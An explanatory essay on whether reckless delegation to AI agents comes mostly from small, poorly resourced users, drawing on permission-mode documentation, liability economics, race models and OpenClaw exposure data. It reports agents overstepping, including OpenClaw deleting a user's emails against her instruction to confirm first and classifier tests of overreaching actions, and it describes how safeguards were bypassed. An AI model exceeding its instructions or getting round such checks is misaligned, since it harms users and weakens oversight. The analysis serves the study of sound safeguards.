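# Whether reckless delegation to AI agents comes mainly from small, poorly resourced users

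## What counts as reckless delegation, and what counts as a small principal

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or making payments. It gets the access it needs from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Many principals grant little access and monitor the agent, but others hand over accounts and live systems with few checks. People often assume that the careless ones are mainly hobbyists and very small firms, whose mistakes would stay small because they have little money or reach.

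Whether reckless delegation comes mainly from small users matters because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. In an essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They expect capabilities to keep rising and want people to focus on limiting the power that capable systems acquire. An agent has far more power inside a bank's payment system than on a student's laptop, even though its capabilities are the same. If the least careful principals are also the weakest, their agents have little power to misuse.

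Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic because they expect markets to punish badly controlled AI, but they allow for two exceptions. A very large deployer might do enormous damage before its poor control of AI put it out of business. An obscure deployer might cause a catastrophe if its agent escaped and copied itself, because the harm would no longer depend on the principal's resources.

### How an agent gets its access

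Agents log in to services with secret keys or tokens, which work like passwords, so anyone who steals one can use it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states that the privileges an agent holds directly determine the risk it can introduce. Its examples of granting too much include a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers tend to give agents a wide set of tools and credentials at the start because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

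An agent's credentials determine what it can do, and other settings determine whether it has to ask first. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a range of these settings. In Manual mode, the software asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can reduce the number of prompts with standing rules that allow or block particular actions. A narrow rule might let the agent run only a project's tests, while a blanket rule lets it run any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many users set up blanket rules for convenience. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

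In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond the request before they run, but routine steps such as editing files inside the project skip the review. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. In its tests, an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

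Bypass mode turns off the prompts and nearly all the safety checks, so actions run immediately. Anthropic tells users to use it only in isolated environments without internet access, such as containers and virtual machines, which keep software separate from the rest of the computer.

A sandbox, unlike an approval prompt, limits what an action can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the two controls for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval, and the sandbox sets where it can write and whether it can use the network. By default, Codex can write only in its working folders and has no network access. If a user turns off every prompt but leaves the sandbox on, Codex never asks for approval but still cannot change files outside those folders.

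How freely an agent acts without supervision is separate from how much it can access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and almost no access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also separates an agent's autonomy from its access, which it calls "action-space". A survey that counts people who have switched off approval prompts measures only autonomy, not what their agents could damage.

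### When delegation becomes reckless

Delegation is reckless when all of the following are true:

- the agent can reach something valuable, such as money, customer records or a system that other people depend on;
- its access or freedom to act goes well beyond what the task needs;
- no adequate check stands between a bad action and its effect;
- nobody can easily undo what it does.

The procurement scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance meets every condition. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can use the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

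The standard for breadth is least privilege, the security rule that a program gets only the access its job requires. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on add-on skills for agents, takes the rule from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder and applies it to each task separately. An agent may have permission to change a customer database when it is correcting addresses, but the same permission is excessive when it is summarising last month's sales. But breadth alone is a poor test of recklessness, because almost everyone fails it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

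An adequate check is harder to define, but it must be able to stop a bad action. A request in the agent's instructions cannot do that. Anthropic explains that such instructions in Claude Code shape what the model tries to do, while the software's permission rules determine what it can do. A person who approves every prompt without reading it also provides little protection. Checks can be automated, however. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs its own agent in a mandatory sandbox, with automatic review of riskier actions and a network policy that blocks unwanted destinations. Safeguards like these are compensating controls, which limit the harm when an agent has wide freedom. An organisation that uses them well can remove most human approvals without being reckless.

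Whether delegation is reckless often depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, contrasts drafting an email, which the user can throw away, with sending one or deleting a database. OpenAI builds the same distinction into Codex. Codex recommends letting the agent edit freely in a folder under version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files, and giving it read-only access elsewhere.

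Dayos, a software firm described in the IMDA framework, turned these considerations into a procedure. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. The agent does not handle security changes or releases to live systems.

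The same setting can therefore be sensible in one place and reckless in another. Suppose a developer starts an agent in bypass mode inside a throwaway sandbox that holds a copy of some code, with no internet connection and no passwords. If the agent wrecks everything there, the developer can delete the sandbox and start again. But if the developer uses bypass mode on a machine with administrator credentials for the live production database of customers' orders, a single mistaken command can erase the records. If the same credentials also give access to the backups, there may be nothing left to restore. The sandbox must also be properly isolated. OpenAI warns that when Codex has full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

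Whether delegation counts as reckless here does not depend on what the principal knew or intended. In everyday speech, a reckless person sees the danger and carries on. Someone who accepts a product's default settings without learning what they permit may see no danger, but the exposure is the same, and the exposure determines the possible harm.

### Small is not the same as poor

"Small" can refer to headcount or to resources, and the two often don't match. A five-person startup with venture funding may have millions in the bank, a cloud account with a high spending limit and the personal data of everyone who has signed up, while a charity with several hundred staff can have less of all three. The assumption about careless hobbyists concerns resources, because it is reassuring only if careless users have little that an agent could damage or misuse.

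"Resources" covers two different things. Money and security staff help a principal take care, while data and system access determine how much damage an agent can do. A principal can have plenty of data and access without any security staff. For example, a freelance contractor with administrator rights at a dozen client firms is one person, perhaps with modest savings, but an agent running under those rights can reach all twelve firms.

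An employee of a large firm who connects an agent to a work account without approval is hard to classify. One person made the decision, possibly as casually as a hobbyist would, and the firm's security team never saw it. The case still belongs with the large principals because the credentials and data belong to the firm. IMDA holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy. Extending this to an agent nobody approved requires the further argument that the firm issued the account and could have restricted what staff connect to it.

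However, an employee's agent can usually reach only part of the firm's systems and data. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, a junior marketer's unapproved agent can reach the marketer's files, while a database administrator's can reach the database. Either of them is acting as a small principal when using an agent at home to sort family photographs on a personal computer.

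### Three claims that people run together

The claim that reckless delegation comes mainly from small principals can mean at least three things. Telling them apart requires four quantities for each size class: *N*, the number of principals; *a*, the adoption rate (the share of principals who use agents); *r*, the recklessness rate (the share of those users who delegate recklessly); and *w*, the average resources that a reckless delegator's agents can reach. The number of reckless delegators in a class is *N·a·r*, and the total access they hand over is *N·a·r·w*.

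| Name | What it asserts | What must be higher for small principals than for large |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | Small principals who use agents are more likely to delegate recklessly | *r* |
| Count claim | Most reckless delegators are small | *N·a·r* |
| Access claim | Most recklessly delegated access belongs to small principals | *N·a·r·w* |

The count claim can be true when the rate claim is false. Rearranging the comparison of *N·a·r* shows when:

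*N·a* (small) ÷ *N·a* (large) > *r* (large) ÷ *r* (small)

Most reckless delegators are small if the number of small agent users for every large one is greater than the number of times as reckless the large ones are. Individuals and small firms vastly outnumber large organisations, so the first number is probably high unless small principals hardly use agents. Large principals could then be several times as reckless as small ones, and most reckless delegators would still be small. Finding that most offenders are small is therefore no evidence that small principals are less careful.

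The access claim is stricter than the count claim, because it holds only if the ratio of small reckless delegators to large ones exceeds the ratio of *w* for large principals to *w* for small ones. If a typical large offender exposes thousands of times as much as a typical small one, the count claim can be true because most offenders are hobbyists, while the access claim is false. The access claim is also the one that the reassuring assumption requires, since it concerns how much power careless principals give to agents.

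These comparisons depend on the unit of counting. Suppose a firm has 500 staff who use agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of delegating recklessly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A survey that asks whether anyone in the company has delegated recklessly will make large firms look much worse than small ones, even if their staff are equally careful. Counting people instead removes this effect, but it reduces the numerical lead of small principals, because large firms employ many people. Either unit works if *N*, *a*, *r* and *w* all use it.

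*w* is the least certain of the four. Money, medical records and control of a power station have no common unit, and a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Formal permissions may also understate *w*. In an August notice prompted by an incident of unexpected agent behaviour, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities as one factor that makes unsafe actions more likely. An agent with that ability may reach systems its principal never gave it permission to access.

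## The case that caution grows with size and resources

People have two main reasons to expect small users to be more careless. A large organisation that handles AI badly can lose customers, licences and money, and it employs people whose job is to prevent that. Someone with few assets has less to lose, and usually nobody else reviews their decision to give an agent access.

### Market pressure and low-stakes testing

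Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI will err too often to make business sense, so they expect markets to punish it. They want regulation to reinforce that pressure and fill the gaps it leaves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI system to prove itself on unimportant work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. They regard this gradual process as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. In their example, someone sends a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it, so it never reaches important work.

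Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse outcomes, and Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety. By 2025 Uber had sold its unit under pressure and Cruise was about to shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, since losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Tesla fits the pattern less clearly. It was also aggressive, and by 2025 it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was too early to tell how these would affect it.

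The comparison shows that carelessness can be expensive, but it is weak evidence that caution grows with size, because all four companies had plenty of money and still differed widely in how careful they were. The less careful firms were also penalized only after they had put cars on public roads. If markets take years to remove careless firms, many that are careless with AI agents may still be in business.

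Large organisations don't always test properly either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

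Narayanan and Kapoor write about deployers in general and do not claim that hobbyists are the reckless ones, but their argument can be extended to hobbyists. The pressures they describe work through customers, licences, lawsuits and internal testing. A hobbyist running an agent on a personal computer has no customers to lose and no licence for a regulator to revoke. If these pressures make deployers careful, people who do not face them should be less careful.

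### Why people with few assets may take less care

Liability law is supposed to make people careful by making them pay for the harm they cause others. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when they cannot pay in full. A court can order full payment, but it cannot collect more than the party owns.

In Shavell's model, each party chooses how much care to take. Call the cost of that care *x*, the probability of an accident *p(x)*, the harm from an accident *L* and the party's assets *y*. More care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

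*x* + *p(x)*·*L*

Now take a party that is neutral about risk and has to pay whenever it causes harm. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimises this instead:

*x* + *p(x)*·*y*

Because the party's assets (*y*) are smaller than the loss from an accident (*L*), the party gains less from preventing an accident than society does, so it takes too little care. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

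Shavell's example is a party with $30,000 that could cause $100,000 of harm. Suppose the party is a freelancer whose agent could leak a client's data. Isolating the agent properly would take effort worth $1,000 and would cut the chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. That lowers the expected harm by $2,000, so the effort is worthwhile for society. But it lowers the freelancer's expected payment by only $600, because the freelancer cannot pay more than $30,000. A freelancer who considers only the money will therefore not isolate the agent properly.

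This assumes strict liability, where the freelancer pays for any leak. Under a negligence rule, people pay only if they failed to take proper care, so isolating the agent removes the whole expected payment. Shavell shows that the problem shrinks under negligence but does not disappear. The table shows the freelancer's total expected cost at different levels of assets.

| Freelancer's assets | Without isolation, either rule | With isolation, strict liability | With isolation, negligence |
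|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $900 | $1,300 | $1,000 |
| $40,000 | $1,200 | $1,400 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The freelancer isolates the agent under either rule if they have $100,000. If they have $40,000, isolation is cheaper only under negligence, and if they have $30,000, it isn't cheaper under either rule.

Insurance could help, but people with few assets have less reason to buy it. If the party with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear. Insurance gives customers a reason to take precautions if insurers can check those precautions and set premiums accordingly, but if insurers cannot check, insured people may become less careful. Shavell (2005) analysed rules that require people to have enough assets or liability insurance before they take up a risky activity, but anyone can download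 an agent without meeting such a requirement.

The judgment-proof problem is a good reason to expect some small principals to be careless, but in the model, a party's incentive to take care depends on its assets relative to the harm it could cause. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A startup that holds a million people's personal data may be in the same position, even if it is well funded. A large company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

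The model covers only harm to others. If an agent deletes its user's family photographs, the user bears the whole loss, however little money they have. So the model predicts that poorly resourced users will be careless with other people's data and systems, which many hobbyists' agents have no access to.

### The gates in large organisations

A person working alone can decide to install an agent and have it running the same afternoon. In a large organisation, other people can often prevent this or find out afterwards. Procurement staff can refuse to buy the product, and the security team can restrict what runs on work computers and what connects to company accounts. Auditors can ask who approved the access. An insurer can charge more if precautions are poor, and in some industries a regulator can stop the activity. In aviation, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor report that regulators have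 held AI to existing safety standards.

Several of these gates came into use in early 2026, when a free AI agent called OpenClaw became popular. On 3 February, *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (Ullrich, 2026) pointed security teams to scripts that search computers for it. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* told organisations not to run it on company devices and to treat any copy on their networks as a potential security incident. On 11 March, the Chinese authorities restricted its installation on office devices in government agencies and state-run enterprises, according to *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026). Bank employees had to declare any copies they had already installed for review.

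Someone who ran OpenClaw at home on a personal computer faced none of these gates. The main obstacles were a warning on the setup screen and a public statement from its creator, Peter Steinberger, that most non-technical people should not install it. The gates give large organisations more chances to catch a mistake, although how well they work in practice is a separate question.

### OpenClaw and its users' mistakes

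OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is the best evidence that many individuals delegate carelessly. Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can automate tasks across local files, email, calendars and other accounts, and run commands on the computer. It needs the user's keys and account credentials to do this. It can also extend itself by installing add-on skills from a marketplace or changing its own code.

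Users have a strong incentive to grant all this access, because OpenClaw is most useful when it can reach a person's whole digital life (Krebs on Security, 2026). *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described using OpenClaw, and found that users kept widening the agent's access. One person with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web on its own. Another was trying to get it a phone number and a debit card. This finding comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, so it does not show what share of users did this.

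Many users also left their agents open to strangers. OpenClaw is designed to keep its control panel on the local computer or behind a protected connection, but *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, found more than 21,000 installations on the public internet on 31 January 2026.

*OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz of the security firm Bitsight, explains how users exposed the agent's control panel to the internet. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and set the control panel to accept connections from any network. OpenClaw blocked the insecure connection, but its error message named the setting that would get around the block. Users who changed that setting still needed a password or token, but the software accepted one as short as a single letter. Before the software was renamed OpenClaw, users could turn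 authentication off completely. Anyone who got into the control panel could use every account connected to the agent.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people installed OpenClaw. By August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, according to Ma and colleagues, but people can star a project without installing it. Some computers also ran OpenClaw without their owners' knowledge. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, in which a malicious official update installed OpenClaw on thousands of systems without consent.

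Estimates of the number of exposed installations also differ widely:

- Cruz counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a figure of 40,214 from the security firm SecurityScorecard, which considered 63% of the installations it observed vulnerable.
- SecurityScorecard's figure reached 135,000 later in February, according to CyberDesserts, whose own search found 63,070 on 31 March.
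- VentureBeat reports a search on 24 March that found about 500,000.

The last two figures come from searches of Censys data only a week apart, so the searches probably counted different things. CyberDesserts notes that two methods can give results on the same day that differ by a factor of 1,000.

Even an exact count of exposed installations would not measure how many users delegated recklessly. Some exposed agents may have had access only to an empty rented server, while agents that no scan could find may have had access to their owners' email and bank accounts. Without the total number of installations, nobody can work out what share of users left theirs exposed.

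The fall in exposure between February and the end of March suggests that many users responded to warnings. But CyberDesserts stresses that closing the control panel to outsiders does not reduce what the agent itself can do.

Some of the harm came from the agents and some from attackers. In late February Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how OpenClaw had started deleting the emails in her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Attackers also uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Bitdefender found almost 900, nearly 20% of the packages there. Some stole passwords and keys, and others gave the attacker control of the computer.

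James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people were installing OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it first. This fits the picture of the careless hobbyist. Most of the protections Wilson had in mind, such as a virtual machine and strict firewall rules, are routine for a security team but unfamiliar to most people at home.

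### Who ran OpenClaw

Much less is known about who these users were. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing population of non-technical users, but Krebs on Security reports that such agents were becoming popular with developers and IT workers. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a survey of 436 OpenClaw users, of whom 42% were students, 21% were academics or researchers and 37% were industry professionals. Most had a postgraduate degree.

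Students usually have little money, so Du's figures are some evidence that many users were poorly resourced. However, Du recruited people through a survey platform and online communities interested in AI, and they may not represent OpenClaw users as a whole. The survey also did not ask what access people had given their agents, so it cannot show whether the students were less careful than the professionals.

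Internet scans may not be a better way to separate homes from companies. For *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security firm Hunt.io looked up the networks of 2,500 exposed addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting providers. Only 20 were on the networks of internet service providers, which connect most homes, and 16 were on business-class connections.

These figures do not settle the question because a cloud address identifies the company that owns the server, not the customer who rents it. A student and a bank's engineering team can rent servers from the same provider. Home routers and company firewalls also tend to block incoming connections, so a scan will miss many agents in both places. The figures suggest only that most exposed installations were not on a home computer.

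Cruz had a similar problem matching exposed installations to industries. Technology was the largest sector, but it includes cloud providers, which rent servers to anyone for about $5. Bitsight also found installations in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. These are harder to explain as hobby projects, and Cruz thinks they may mean that OpenClaw was already running inside corporate networks.

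Other security firms found more direct evidence of use at work:

- Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, reported that employees were using the agent in 22% of the customer environments of Token Security, a security company.
- Bitdefender found that employees had put hundreds of agents on corporate machines, often with broad access to the disk and the command line.

Neither figure gives the share of employees who used OpenClaw, and counting whole companies makes large ones look worse. Bitdefender's data comes only from business environments, so it cannot show whether people were more careful at work than at home. Both companies sell security products to businesses, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

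Personal and work use of agents often overlap. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* describes employees who try out an agent in their spare time and then connect it to company email and cloud services.

A case from February shows how much such an agent can reach. Cato Networks (2026) found someone on a criminal forum asking $25,000 in cryptocurrency for access to the computer of a British automation company's chief executive. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw agent. The executive had set it up as a personal assistant, much as a hobbyist might, but it held company databases as well as personal conversations and keys to a share-trading account.

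Many individuals gave OpenClaw broad access without adequate protection, some of them at work. But no source compares the access and safeguards of small and large users, so OpenClaw's history does not show that small users were more careless. People who rushed to install an unfinished hobby project are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who uses agents.

### Where market pressure fails

Market pressure may make most large organisations careful, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow for arms races as an exception, alongside very large deployers and obscure ones. In an arms race, competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate control, and the safer ones lose out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, including in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing factories. Companies in these industries could pass the cost of poor safety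 on to workers and customers, who found it hard to judge how safe a workplace or product was. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs themselves.

Whether agents follow the same course depends partly on how easily people can trace harm to a particular deployer. After a car crash, people usually know whose car it was. Social media companies have felt much less pressure than carmakers because researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation systems cause. A leak from a company's agent could be closer to the social media case, since customers may never learn where their stolen data came from. Critics of the market argument also say that the most aggressive adopters set the pace for everyone else.

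Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a very large deployer whose single agent controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. This scenario contradicts the idea that caution grows with size, because the company's size protects it from discipline until the damage is done. They see the concentration of power as the deeper problem in such a case, and favour decentralisation and greater resilience as the response.

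They treat the escape of an obscure deployer's agent as a problem of misaligned AI, which they consider the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would rely mainly on defences outside the AI system, such as better cybersecurity. But an obscure project can affect many people without anything escaping. In early 2026 Matt Schlicht had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and said he had written none of its code. Within a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to Krebs on Security. VentureBeat reports that the data Moltbook exposed included 1.5 million access tokens.

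## The case that competition makes well-funded principals careless

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often led companies to neglect safety, but they expect regulation to stop this. Until it does, money may not make an organisation careful, because the best-funded organisations also compete for the largest rewards.

### The most aggressive adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The group, the AI Futures Project, replies that the organizations using this software are the most conservative adopters, and that the most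 aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads.

Many of the paper's examples are people who adopted AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update in July 2025. After its developers briefly took it down and restored it, millions of people kept consulting it.

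These examples are evidence of fast adoption but not of reckless delegation, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. They do cast doubt on approval checks in large organisations, since a hospital's procurement staff cannot hold back a tool that doctors open for themselves.

The AI Futures Project expects three groups of adopters to matter most:

- AI labs, which face little regulation, are very skilled at using AI and can adopt their own latest models immediately.
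- Government, especially politicians and their staff. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.
- The military. The US Defense Department had recently signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Well-funded principals' agents could have access to far more than a hobbyist's. If these principals also delegated recklessly, the access claim would probably be false, no matter how many hobbyists were careless.

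Narayanan and Kapoor dispute part of this. They noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a whole schedule of tariffs from a chatbot in one session. Hours are also a poor measure of the risk from delegation, because a single session with the right credentials can do more damage than months of ordinary use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor see no rush by governments to adopt AI haphazardly. They argue that accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, so governments have no obvious reason to race. The essay does not cover military AI, so it does not address the third group.

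Later evidence about the labs supports the AI Futures Project's claim about speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete 12-hour tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

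Labs are therefore aggressive users, but they may still limit what their agents can reach, as OpenAI does with its mandatory sandbox. The argument that competition makes them careless needs a reason why a firm in a race would give up safeguards it wants to keep.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and shows that every team can want a safe result and still choose to take large risks.

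Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

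Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the cost balance when

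*s*·*e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The danger falls if the teams are less hostile to each other, or if *μ* is larger, so that skill counts for more and skipping precautions for less.

The results change when teams know more, which affects whether weak or strong teams are the careless ones. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and *e* equal to 1, a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while one with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. If better-funded teams are also more capable, this version of the model predicts that poorly funded teams will be more careless.

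If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*·(1 − *e*). Catching up is worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up. With *e* equal to 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

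A strong team with a close rival can be very dangerous, whatever its resources. AI labs may be in roughly this position, because their product releases and published test results let rivals see who is ahead and by how much.

A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, in a comment collected under *ai arms race*, objects that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. This weakens the trade-off between safety and speed, at least for failures that would spoil the product. The model also assumes a single decisive prize. Armstrong and colleagues think it can apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage, but a firm that uses agents to process invoices competes for customers year after year rather than in a race of that kind.

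### A game between two ordinary firms

A simpler game fits such firms better. Two firms share a market worth 100, and each either limits its agents carefully or delegates broadly without adequate checks. If they make the same choice, each takes 50. If only one delegates broadly, it works faster and takes 70, leaving 30 for its careful rival. Broad delegation also carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs the firm *L*, so its expected cost is 0.1*L*. The table shows a firm's expected payoff from each choice.

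| Firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival delegates broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 70 − 0.1*L* | 50 − 0.1*L* |

Broad delegation is better against a careful rival if 70 − 0.1*L* is more than 50, and against a rival that delegates broadly if 50 − 0.1*L* is more than 30. Both conditions hold when *L* is below 200, so a firm that cares only about its expected income will then delegate broadly whatever its rival does.

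If an accident would cost 100, both firms delegate broadly and each can expect 40. Each could expect 50 if both were careful, but a firm that becomes careful while its rival does not will drop to 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves both worse off.

The game does not specify how rich the firms are, and poor firms are careless in it too. A firm cannot lose more than it has, which is the basis of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. If everything a firm owns, including its winnings, is worth less than 200, its expected loss from an accident is always below 20, while broad delegation always gains it 20. It will therefore delegate broadly even if an accident would cause 10,000 in damage.

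In general, if *p* is the probability of an accident, *A* is the firm's total assets and *g* is what it gains over its rival, broad delegation pays when

*p* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*) < *g*

Suppose broad delegation carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost 1,000. A firm worth 150 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most 15, and it delegates broadly to gain 20. A firm worth 5,000 has an expected loss of 100, so it stays careful even though competition from the careless firm takes some of its customers.

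But if the market is worth ten times as much and the firms divide it in the same proportions, a firm gains 200 from broad delegation. The rich firm's expected loss is still 100, so it now delegates broadly too. Large firms often compete for large markets, which pushes them towards carelessness, but they usually also have more to lose from an accident. Whether small or large principals are more careless therefore depends on how the loss a firm would bear compares with its competitive gain, which its wealth alone does not determine.

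The loss *L* also includes only what the firm would suffer, such as lost customers, fines and downtime. If customers cannot trace a leak to the firm, *L* may be small even though the harm is great, and a rich firm can then be as careless as a poor one.

The game leaves out two things that would improve the outlook. First, it assumes a market of fixed size. If agents enlarged the market so that each firm took 70 when both delegated broadly, each could expect 60 with *L* at 100. Both firms would be better off than if both had been careful, although accidents might still harm outsiders.

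Second, a firm can work fast and still keep some safeguards. Suppose a sandbox and backups cost 5, do not slow the firm down and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%. If *L* is 100, a firm facing a careful rival expects 64 with these safeguards and 60 without them, so it will pay for them. If the firm can lose only 50, it expects 64.5 with them and 65 without, so it will not. Competition favours fast agents in both cases, but it leads firms to drop safeguards only if the safeguards cost more than they save the firm.

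### Investors who can lose only their stake

A startup may be well funded with other people's money. Venture capital funds buy shares in many young companies, expecting most to return little and a few to return a great deal. A fund's possible gain from each company has no fixed limit, but the most it can normally lose is what it invested, because it owes nothing to the people the company harms.

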